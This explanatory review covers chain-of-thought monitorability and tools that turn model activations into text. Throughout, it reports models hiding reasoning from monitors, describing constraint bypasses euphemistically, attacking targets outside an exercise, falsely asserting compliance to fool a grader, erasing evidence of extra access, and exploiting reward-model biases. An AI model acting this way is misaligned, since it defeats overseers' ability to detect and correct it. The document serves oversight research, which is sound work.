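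Tests with planted hints need an adjustment, because the model would sometimes have given the same answer without the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) uses a score that allows for this. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time with a hint and 60 percent without it. At least (90 − 60) / 90, or a third, of its right answers with the hint must then be due to the hint. A monitor that attributes a quarter of those answers to the hint scores 0.25 / 0.33, or about 0.75. The score is capped at 1 and ignores false alarms, so a monitor that attributed every answer to the hint would score 1.

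### What changed between Sol and Astra

A monitor that saw only the scratchpad did worse on Astra than on Sol for most scratchpad lengths. It still did worse on Astra when it could also see the actions. When it saw only the actions, it did better on Astra, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged a hint and partly because Astra hid some of its violations less skillfully. The monitor in these tests was Sol, which may follow its own style of reasoning more easily.

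Most of the decline comes from Astra writing less. At the medium reasoning setting, its scratchpads are much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer scratchpads of equal length, several of the gaps largely closed. An operator who pauses an agent would still notice the full difference, because they can read only what the agent wrote.

In a few tests, Astra's text was less informative than Sol's even at the same length. When a health question included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its scratchpad gave reasons that seemed unrelated to it. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described a similar workaround as normal modular design. OpenAI considers this consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, though not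 necessarily deliberate concealment. An operator who searched the text for words like "bypass" would have caught Sol more often than Astra.

Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its scratchpad. OpenAI gave the models questions along with rules for their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or alternating upper and lower case. In scratchpads of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. When one rule was to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then answered correctly.

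Developers would prefer a model to have little control over its scratchpad, because a model that struggles to change the scratchpad's style when asked would probably also struggle to keep a secret out of it. A high score for control shows only that the model could shape the text if it tried. Control also gets harder as the text gets longer, which is another reason to expect the scratchpad to reveal more on demanding tasks.

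Astra sometimes wrote less in its scratchpad because it knew a monitor would read it. In one test, OpenAI told it to attack a system that would normally have been off limits. At first, the scratchpad revealed the attack every time, so a clean scratchpad would have been excellent evidence that no attack had taken place. OpenAI then told Astra that a monitor would read the scratchpad but not the tool calls. Astra wrote far less, although nobody had asked it to hide anything, and it carried out some successful attacks without writing any reasoning. The monitor now missed some attacks, but a monitor that could also see the actions still caught them all. The effect may depend on the task, because the same kind of notice made no clear difference in another test.

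When OpenAI explicitly instructed the models to evade monitoring, Astra was generally better at it than Sol, but there was no sign that it could hide long, necessary reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

### Is Astra better aligned?

OpenAI's case for releasing a less monitorable model is that it misbehaves less. The table puts the two kinds of evidence side by side.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
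|---|---|---|
| Followed rules about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed rules about how to write its reasoning (UK AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of math problem it solves half the time without a scratchpad | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Simulated coding tasks with a serious misbehavior flag | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
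| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

In the largest comparison, which covered coding, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, had each model continue them in a simulated environment, and used a monitor to look for misbehavior. The monitor raised 73 flags against Sol for serious cases, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and 34 against Astra.

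However, the monitor made these judgments by reading the scratchpads. If Astra's scratchpads contain less evidence of misbehavior, Astra would receive fewer flags even if it behaved the same as Sol. This would explain the whole difference only if the monitor caught serious misbehavior by Astra less than half as often as it caught the same behavior by Sol. The decline in monitorability may not be that large on these tasks, but it could account for part of the improvement.

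The last two rows of the table are more convincing because they depend on what the models did. OpenAI also built the test with warnings and access restrictions after it had finished training Astra, so it could not have been part of Astra's training. In another test built afterwards, Sol tried to get around a refusal that Codex's automated reviewer had just issued in 5 percent of runs, and Astra never did. These results make it likely that Astra really respects limits more often.

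Astra does not always stay within the limits of its task. The UK AI Security Institute gave it difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into someone else's software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

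In a set of test runs that were especially likely to go wrong, Astra wrote about the limits of its assignment every time and still often went beyond them. An operator who paused one of these runs and read Astra's careful discussion of a rule would have learned almost nothing about whether it would obey. Astra also frequently wrote that the environment might be simulated. The institute does not know how much this suspicion influenced Astra's actions, and a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down.

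### Recurrent depth

Two days before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. A language model normally passes each token through a stack of layers once before choosing the next token. With recurrent depth, it sends the result back through some or all of the same layers before choosing. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka explains this with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice, so it performs 44 layers of computation while storing the parameters of only 22.

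Extra passes let the model do more computation between written tokens, so fewer intermediate steps could appear in the scratchpad. A looped model can still write a scratchpad, though, and adding ordinary layers would also increase the computation per token.

OpenAI has not fully confirmed the design. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said that Astra's depth of computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Raschka considers looping highly likely but points out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

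It is also unclear whether looping contributed to the decline in monitorability. Pachocki says the downward trend does not depend on changes in architecture, and OpenAI is "quite confident" that such changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its scratchpad. OpenAI is also fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the scratchpad's text by grading it in training. It found that control increased during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards, and that control rose together with the ability to work without a scratchpad. The company is still looking for the cause.

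Raschka argues that more capable models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. This fits the finding that most of the gap comes from shorter scratchpads. It doesn't explain why Astra described workarounds more euphemistically than its predecessor did in scratchpads of the same length.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of looping directly on two small open models whose number of loops they could change. Under stress tests, raising the number from the default of four to eight reduced monitorability on three of the eight kinds of task and changed it little on the other five. The largest drop was on logic puzzles, where the smaller model's score fell from 77.9 to 41.8 percent. Looped models were not consistently harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. These results show that more looping can reduce monitorability in some conditions, but the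 models are far smaller than Astra, so we cannot infer from them what happened in Astra.

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If other companies copy the method and take it further, future models might do nearly all their reasoning without text. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

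### What people get from reading the text

OpenAI's scores come from a language model that reads every word and answers a specific question. An operator who pauses an agent is more likely to skim the text for anything odd. Experiments on human readers suggest that people often misunderstand how a model uses its scratchpad and overlook what is missing from it.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg asked 80 university graduates which earlier sentence in a scratchpad had influenced a later one. They had found the answer by removing each earlier sentence in turn and having the model write the later one again. Each participant answered 50 questions with four options and got 29 percent right on average, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Even on questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular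 answer was usually wrong.

One question was about a man who runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. Participants had to find the sentence that led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model instead started to say what it should find first. Removing a more obvious choice, the earlier sentence that restates the problem and includes the distance, changed nothing, probably because the model could still read the distance in the original question.

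This example also shows why the result may be less damaging than it sounds. The experiment measured what shaped the next sentence, and a reader could misjudge that while fully understanding the solution. The problems were also so easy that the models may hardly have needed the scratchpad. Still, an operator who wants to correct an agent by changing its reasoning would have to know which sentence matters, or find out by rerunning the agent from an edited scratchpad.

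Language models also have difficulty identifying the important steps. In one solution to a geometry problem that Du and colleagues describe, a sentence about a possible mistake in setting up the problem had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, but the chance rose from about 52 to 94 percent after a similar sentence about a possible mistake in the coordinates of one point. The more capable of the models they used as judges did better than a simple baseline at finding important steps, but remained far from the best achievable score. Special training helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, and much less when it was right. Du and colleagues did not test people, so the study shows only that the text may not contain enough information to determine which steps mattered.

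Finding errors is closer to what an operator does. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture of a social situation, a model's moral judgment of it, and the reasoning behind the judgment. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction, or inserted a detail not in the picture. Participants said whether they saw an error.

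| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error | Likelihood ratio of reporting none |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.72 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 0.37 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 0.40 |

The last column compares how often people reported no error when the reasoning was flawed with how often they did so when it was sound. A reader finding no error is fairly useful evidence that the reasoning has no contradiction or invented detail, but little evidence that it has no missing step. This is a problem for anyone reading Astra's scratchpads, which became less informative mainly by leaving things out.

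People also judged the reasoning by its conclusion. When the model's verdict was right according to the dataset, 31 percent of participants noticed a missing step. When the verdict was wrong, 27 percent reported an error in reasoning that the researchers considered sound. An operator may therefore read an agent's reasoning least critically when it leads to the action the operator wanted.

Many people who missed an omission also trusted the result, but Park and colleagues give conflicting figures for how many. In an appendix, people missed the omission and still reported high agreement or trust in 42 percent of cases with a correct verdict and 35 percent with an incorrect one. The main text puts the overall figure at 27.5 percent. The lower figure is probably more reliable, because the appendix's margins of error would require about 250 people in each omission group, and splitting 800 participants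 among eight groups gives only about 100. By either figure, omissions led to misplaced trust more often than the other errors did.

People also reported an error in 50.4 percent of cases when the reasoning used words like "might" and "possibly", but in only 40.5 percent when it used words like "definitely" and "clearly". Their agreement and trust hardly changed, so the confident wording seems to have made them look less closely without convincing them more.

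These participants read short moral arguments about pictures, which are very different from an agent's notes on a software bug. An expert might notice a missing step in familiar code much more often. Some participants may also have noticed the gap but thought the step was too obvious to state.

A more specific question might help an operator spot omissions. Park and colleagues gave the same reasoning to a language model and asked whether it contained an error. The model flagged 31 percent of the omissions and 20 percent of the sound examples. When the prompt defined the three types of error, the model flagged 79 percent of the omissions with no increase in false alarms. A prompt that focused on omissions raised this to 90 percent, but the model then also flagged half of the sound examples. Before opening the scratchpad, an operator could similarly list what the agent should have considered,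 though the study did not test whether this works for people.

### When the operator sees only a summary

Outside operators usually get at most a summary of the scratchpad, and OpenAI has hidden most of the raw text from users since its first reasoning model, o1. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may remove the hesitation and backtracking that a reader needs to judge how sure the model was, and may make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. They did not test this, but Park and colleagues' findings make it a worrying possibility, because a summary has to leave things out and could easily sound more confident than the original.

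When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on long simulated hacking tasks through the customer interface, up to 80 percent of the reasoning summaries were missing. The institute had planned to use such summaries for monitoring. An operator who pauses an agent and finds no summary may not know whether the model wrote no reasoning or the company's software failed to provide a summary.

The raw text is becoming harder to read as well. The institute found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and more often unclear, although people could usually understand it. The institute also has preliminary evidence that the text may become less legible in the later steps of a long task, when an operator is most likely to need to read it.

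Outsiders cannot measure any of this without the developers' help. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose that companies publish five indicators with each major model:

| Indicator | What the company would provide |
|---|---|
| Access | Raw scratchpads and relevant details of the model's design, for qualified outside evaluators |
| Naturalness | An average readability score from 0 to 4 |
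| Faithfulness | Results from several tests of whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning |
| Detection | The share of harmful behavior that the company's monitoring misses |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the scratchpad than with the actions alone |

Access to the scratchpads comes first because outsiders need it to check the other four. It would also help settle the argument about recurrent depth, since evaluators could examine the design. Operators would probably find the uplift figure most useful, because it indicates whether reading the scratchpad is worth the time when they already have a tool log.

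Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published only part of this information. Each indicator had been reported by at least one of them, which suggests that reporting all of them is feasible. However, the companies use different tests, so their results are hard to compare.

Companies have reasons to keep raw scratchpads private. Competitors could use them to train their own models, and the text sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to approved evaluators and researchers. Several developers have already shared raw reasoning with the evaluator METR under agreed terms.

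Disclosure might also deter companies from letting monitorability decline, although OpenAI disclosed the decline in Astra, drew a lot of criticism, and released the model anyway. The company says it will not accept further decline beyond an unspecified limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. The proposed indicators also describe the raw scratchpad, so a customer who sees only summaries would still not know how much they leave out.

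## Turning the activations of Claude models into text

When an agent does much of its reasoning without writing it down, its activations may be the only evidence of why it acted. But an operator needs a tool to read them, even to tell whether the agent was working on a login bug or trying to hide something.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that turns activations into short English descriptions. Anthropic used the method in its safety checks of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deploying them. Anthropic's customers cannot use it on Claude models because they have no access to the activations. The researchers have released versions for several openly downloadable models.

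### From an activation to a description and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation.

The researchers take the activation for a single token at a single layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. They insert it into the verbalizer's prompt where a word would normally go. The verbalizer, which does not see the transcript, writes four or five short passages describing the activation. The reconstructor then tries to rebuild the activation from those passages alone. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

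Training tries to make this error as small as possible:

error = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the description, and R(z) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from it. The error for one description is the sum of the squared differences between each number in h and the matching number in R(z). If an activation had only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, a description that led to 0.8 and 0.6 would have an error of 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.08. One that led to 0 and 1 would have an error of 0.36 + 0.04, or 0.40, so training would favor the first description.

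The researchers report the result as the share of the variation between activations that survives the round trip:

share recovered = 1 − error / error from always guessing the average activation

The finished versions for three Claude models recover between 0.6 and 0.8.

An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. This brought the share recovered to 0.3 or 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it further. The descriptions are in readable English because of the training on summaries. The formula doesn't require them to be readable or true.

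The descriptions have some connection to what the model does next. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor build an activation from each version. They added the difference between these two activations to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model ended its line with "mouse" or "house".

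### Two other ways to read an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take one or more activations and answer a question asked in ordinary language, such as whether a review is positive. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained these models on roughly one million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after an activation.

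The researchers tested the oracles on models that others had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier tool that looks inside the model. The lead was smaller, at 59 percent to 52 percent, on a different task where models secretly followed encoded instructions.

An operator with a specific suspicion would probably prefer an oracle, since a description may never mention the subject. But the question can also suggest the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about a response on bypassing electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names. A description that mentions, unprompted, that the user seems to be Russian is better evidence than an oracle answering "yes" when asked whether the user seems to be Russian.

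The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces, produces a list of words. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that shows how small changes in a calculation's inputs affect its outputs. The researchers measured how a small change to an activation in a middle layer affects the model's final layer, at that token and at later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get one such table, J, for each layer. They can then apply it to any activation h:

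word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

W is the model's table for converting its final layer into a score for each word, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activation makes the model more likely, on average, to say at some point. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. On another prompt, the lens showed the model recognizing suspicious search results as a prompt injection, an attempt to slip it instructions through a web page.

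| Reader | What the operator gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | A paragraph on whatever the activation seems to contain | Invents details and costs the most to run |
| Activation oracle | An answer to a chosen question | The question can suggest a false answer |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of single words | Gives no relation between the words |

The lens takes little compute because reading an activation requires only a few multiplications and no new text, but its lists can be ambiguous. If "test" appeared while the auth.ts agent was working, it could refer to the program's tests or to a suspicion that the whole task was a test.

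### Signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test

Developers put models through simulated emergencies to see whether the models do anything dangerous. If a model recognizes the simulation, its good behavior is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to attempt blackmail. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to, and its written reasoning didn't mention suspecting a test. But a description of its activations included the phrase "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

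To find out how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and generated a description for each token. A second model checked the descriptions for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, and flagged the transcript if at least one description showed such a sign. The results for several settings come from the paper and from Anthropic's summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

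| Setting | Transcripts flagged |
|---|---|
| Test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems | 26% |
| Claude Code sessions inside Anthropic | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

The model never expressed such a suspicion in the destructive coding test. Anthropic says the descriptions showed a similar pattern for Mythos Preview, but these percentages are for Opus 4.6 only. Both flagged Claude Code sessions were about designing evaluations, so the descriptions may simply reflect that topic.

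These rates are per transcript, and the rate per token is far lower. If each token had the same independent chance of a flag, a rate of 16 percent per transcript would correspond to about one flagged token in 290. An operator who paused a destructive coding test and read the description of one random token would almost always find nothing. Even the descriptions of 50 tokens can miss a suspicion. In the blackmail test, the model openly stated a suspicion in more transcripts than the method flagged, and the descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement showed no sign of it.

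A flag at one moment is more informative than the lack of one, but nobody can say by how much. That would require knowing how often flags appear when the model suspects a test and when it doesn't, and its suspicions can't be observed directly. The researchers therefore checked whether the rate of flags changed in the expected direction. Flags became more common when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a representation of being tested, and less common when they pushed the other way. In eleven tests that they rewrote to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same.

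This makes the method useful for comparing many sessions, for example to learn which of two versions of a test looks more artificial. The researchers warn that a rate of 20 percent doesn't show that the model suspects a test a fifth of the time.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but doubt that these checks show that it is a belief about being tested. A representation of artificial wording or a benchmark's usual format would respond in much the same way. Some of the flagged descriptions fit this reading, such as one for SWE-bench that mentioned only a match with that benchmark's format.

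Research on the Jacobian lens provides a more direct test. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens's output. When the researchers removed the corresponding representations, the model sometimes showed new malicious behavior. The representations therefore affected the model's behavior, whatever they were.

### What the descriptions added to a single transcript

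In one training task, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are shortcuts that generate code automatically. It used one anyway and added the line `No_macro_used=True` to its program. The descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and to the line as a way to mislead that grader. The model did not mention this in its written output.

An operator who paused the model there could have found the violation without the activations, because the macro and the false statement were both in the code. The descriptions are evidence about whether the false statement was a mistake or an attempt to get past a check. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions a more serious case, in which an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra access to a system and then removed the evidence. The descriptions presented the cleanup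 as an attempt to avoid detection.

In both cases, the suspicious action already made concealment plausible, and the descriptions made it more so. Researchers also chose to report these cases, so they cannot show how often descriptions mention concealment when a model has made an innocent mistake.

Descriptions can also make an agent look less guilty. In another test, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. An operator who saw the mismatch in the tool log might conclude that Claude had knowingly misreported the result.

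The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then fell back on that answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that Claude had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. They checked the first finding with attribution graphs, which trace which internal features influenced an output. The graphs showed that Claude drew on both the tool's result and its own answer, but more strongly on its own.

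An operator could instruct an agent that trusts its own arithmetic over a faulty tool to report conflicts between its answer and the tool's, but would need to supervise an agent that planned to deceive much more closely. The description alone would have been weak evidence for choosing between these responses, and the attribution graph made the case much stronger.

### Hidden motives and patterns over many readings

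Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive. It first learned from invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. It then learned to exploit most of these biases while hiding that it did so. One bias favored chocolate in recipes, so the model would add chocolate to an omelette recipe.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate this model, and counted it as successful if it discovered that the odd habits came from knowledge of these biases. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3 percent of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent triggered an odd habit, read descriptions of the model's activations across the whole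 response, and found several that mentioned known biases in reward models.

The tool made success at least four times as likely, but most audits still failed. Every audit was of the model with the hidden motive, so the experiment did not measure how often auditors would wrongly accuse a normal model. Even if they never did, an audit that used the tool and found nothing would have a likelihood ratio of 0.85 to 0.88, which offers very little reassurance.

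An operator also cannot expect a single pause to reveal such a motive. The descriptions that revealed it appeared most often at the token that opens the model's turn. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not that the model was exploiting biases in general.

Reading many activations helped Anthropic find out why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the descriptions of the activations kept mentioning Russian long before the model used it, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Transcripts in four other languages showed the same pattern. The researchers suspected that in some training examples the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not, and they later found such examples.

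### Invented details

Descriptions often mention things that are not in the text. For the carrot rhyme, one description quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighboring tokens. So the researchers read descriptions for themes and give more weight to repeated claims.

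The problem looks worse in smaller, openly available models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare each claim with the source text. In each of the four released versions they examined, more than three quarters of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. For a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three wrong names. The measure is strict, because a correct claim about the model's own processing could count as unsupported if the text did not imply it.

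Lek and colleagues also retrained three open models and found that invented content increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate in Claude models, so the trend may depend on the model or how it was measured. Either way, more training of this kind does not seem to solve the problem.

The same descriptions contained a lot of correct information. Another model, given only the released versions' descriptions, could identify properties of the source text, such as its topic or tense, about 79 to 86 percent of the time. It picked the true continuation from ten options at least 96 percent of the time. A wrong name can still help the reconstructor if it is the right kind of name, which is probably why training does not remove such errors.

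Lek and colleagues propose a reconstructor that considers the whole range of activations a description could fit, rather than a single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that rules out up and down is informative, but it doesn't improve a single best guess, because the average of the remaining directions is still zero. The new method rewards such descriptions. It reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78 to 61 percent on one model and from 84 to 72 percent on another, with little change in usefulness.

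Rewarding true claims directly can make descriptions vague. Bazzani and Mossing tried this on a text about a Korean language event that offered Cornell gift cards. The standard description placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the one produced with this reward mentioned only a "likely university setting". When they saved the reward for a short final phase of training, accuracy improved substantially and the descriptions became only slightly vaguer.

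An operator can catch an invented name in seconds by checking the transcript, but there is no similar way to check a claim that the agent wanted to avoid detection. Nobody knows whether claims about an agent's motives are more or less accurate than claims about names.

### A good likeness without an explanation

Šekrst and Geld's main objection would apply even if the descriptions were always factually correct. The reconstructor needs enough information to identify the activation, but that information may have little to do with what the activation does. Even a description that allows a perfect reconstruction might not explain the activation's role in the model.

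In their example, a description first links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. The second part, which an operator would care about most, could be false and the score would hardly change, as long as its wording pointed to the same kind of activation.

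The best evidence that these descriptions capture something the model uses comes from experiments in which researchers edited a description and the model's behavior changed. In one, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions indicated a reward for even numbers, and it usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and used the difference to adjust the activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it must have changed something the model used to choose its answer.

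Šekrst and Geld accept the result but point out that the evidence came from changing the activation and watching the model, not from the reconstruction score. They also doubt that the result reveals a belief, since a representation of the instructions would respond to the edit in the same way. The researchers recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and testing them in other ways. Šekrst and Geld reply that such tests are easiest for ordinary behavior and hardest for hidden aims, which the tool is supposed to find.

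Bazzani and Mossing's results give this objection some support. They showed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they checked whether it would have done so without the mark. They then tested how well the descriptions distinguished errors the mark had caused from other errors. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and changes that helped on most other tasks did not help. They also cite an earlier study in which natural language autoencoders were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behavior.

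A description is therefore better evidence of what the agent was thinking about than of why it acted. If a description suggests that the auth.ts agent loosened a test because of a deadline in the prompt, the operator can check this by removing the deadline and running that step again.

### Readers that reconstruct the nearby text

A verbalizer might also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then describe that text. Its output would look insightful, but the operator would learn nothing from it that wasn't already in the transcript. Researchers call this text inversion, and it makes many of the tests hard to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on most of their measurements.

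Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, ruled out this explanation in one setting. They trained three copies of each of four open models, one to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". They then gave all three copies the same text, which contained none of these words. The released verbalizers, which had not been trained on the copies, named the word that copy was concealing at 12 to 25 percent of the tokens in this text, and one of the other two words at no more than 2.8 percent.

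When a copy is hiding a particular word, the verbalizer's text for a single token is at least four times as likely to include that word as when the copy is hiding a different one. Only the activations differed between the copies, so the information must have come from them. The test also shows that a verbalizer can work on a modified version of its model without retraining. However, a single hidden word is much simpler than a motive, and training had made the word central to everything these models did.

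In another test, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. The model did better with descriptions of its activations than with the text for almost every wording of the question. This suggests the activations held information the model did not use when asked directly. The advantage may not last as models improve, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate with only the text.

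### Oracles with blind spots and false confidence

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model it will inspect can make the oracle less accurate. They trained models to conceal a word and then trained oracles on the activations of those models. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the unmodified model recovered the word 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35 percent for those trained on a model hiding the same word.

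The word was still detectable inside the oracles that failed to name it. They seem to have learned to omit the one concept that was always present in their training. An operator would see a fluent answer with no sign that anything was missing, so a new oracle needs testing on known secrets of the kind it is meant to find.

Asking an oracle how sure it is does not help an operator tell whether its answer is right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared ways of estimating confidence on the secret-word task. One oracle rated its confidence at 100 out of 100 for essentially every answer, right or wrong. Another gave higher ratings, on average, when it was wrong.

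An answer is more likely to be correct if it recurs when the same question is asked repeatedly. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 47 to 94 percent, but only about a fifth of the cases remained. An operator could use this method to decide which answers deserve a closer look, as long as they don't treat the discarded cases as safe.

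A list of possible answers also helps. When Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech had the oracles score 20 candidate words instead of writing freely, accuracy rose from 22–43 percent to 53–65 percent. The oracles evidently had information that their free answers left out. But this method always selects one of the candidates, even if the true answer is not on the list, and someone looking for an unknown motive has no complete list.

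Yes-or-no answers can also mislead because, as Bauer and colleagues found, some oracles tended to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for flattery, the answers were right half the time, no better than chance. Yet the probabilities the oracle gave to "Yes" and "No" ranked a case with flattery above one without it 83 percent of the time, so an operator would have learned more from the probabilities than from the answers.

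### Choosing which tokens to read

Anthropic's verbalizers generate about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A coding session of 23,000 tokens, the low end of the range that Hutter and Pradel cite, would require more than 11 million tokens of descriptions, which someone would then have to read or search. Describing only 50 of the session's tokens would produce about 25,000 tokens of descriptions, which is manageable during a pause but leaves nearly all of the session undescribed.

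The choice of tokens therefore matters. In their token-selection study, Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions, one for every token in four collections of transcripts. A language model judged whether each description was relevant to the threat being studied, such as a hidden instruction or a lie. In three of the collections, between 1 and 30 percent of descriptions were relevant, depending on the model. Where the position of a hidden instruction was known, tokens inside it were 13 to 66 times as likely to have a relevant description as tokens outside it.

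They then looked for ways to find these tokens before generating any descriptions. They tried 13 measurements of the model's computation, such as how surprising each token was. A simpler ranking usually did better, using only a token's position and whether it belonged to the instructions, the user's message, the reply or the formatting between them. On three of the four collections, describing the top 5 percent of tokens kept about 96 percent of the success rate achieved by describing all of them.

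This ranking learned from labeled examples, and within each collection the threat was always in the same part of the conversation. An operator may lack these advantages, since an agent can go wrong at any step of a long task. A relevant description also may not indicate an attack. In the fourth collection, the model had instructions to protect an access code, and most descriptions counted as relevant even when there was no attack.

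Another way to save money is to average the activations of neighboring tokens and describe the result. Bazzani and Mossing tested this on clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, keeping cases where Qwen3-8B invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions revealed the invention with phrases such as "mock license records". Such phrases appeared in only about 1 percent of descriptions when the model had invented nothing. Averaging made these signs more common until the averaged tokens extended beyond the invented passage. It made signs of secret words less common, because it diluted information that was concentrated at the start of the model's turn.

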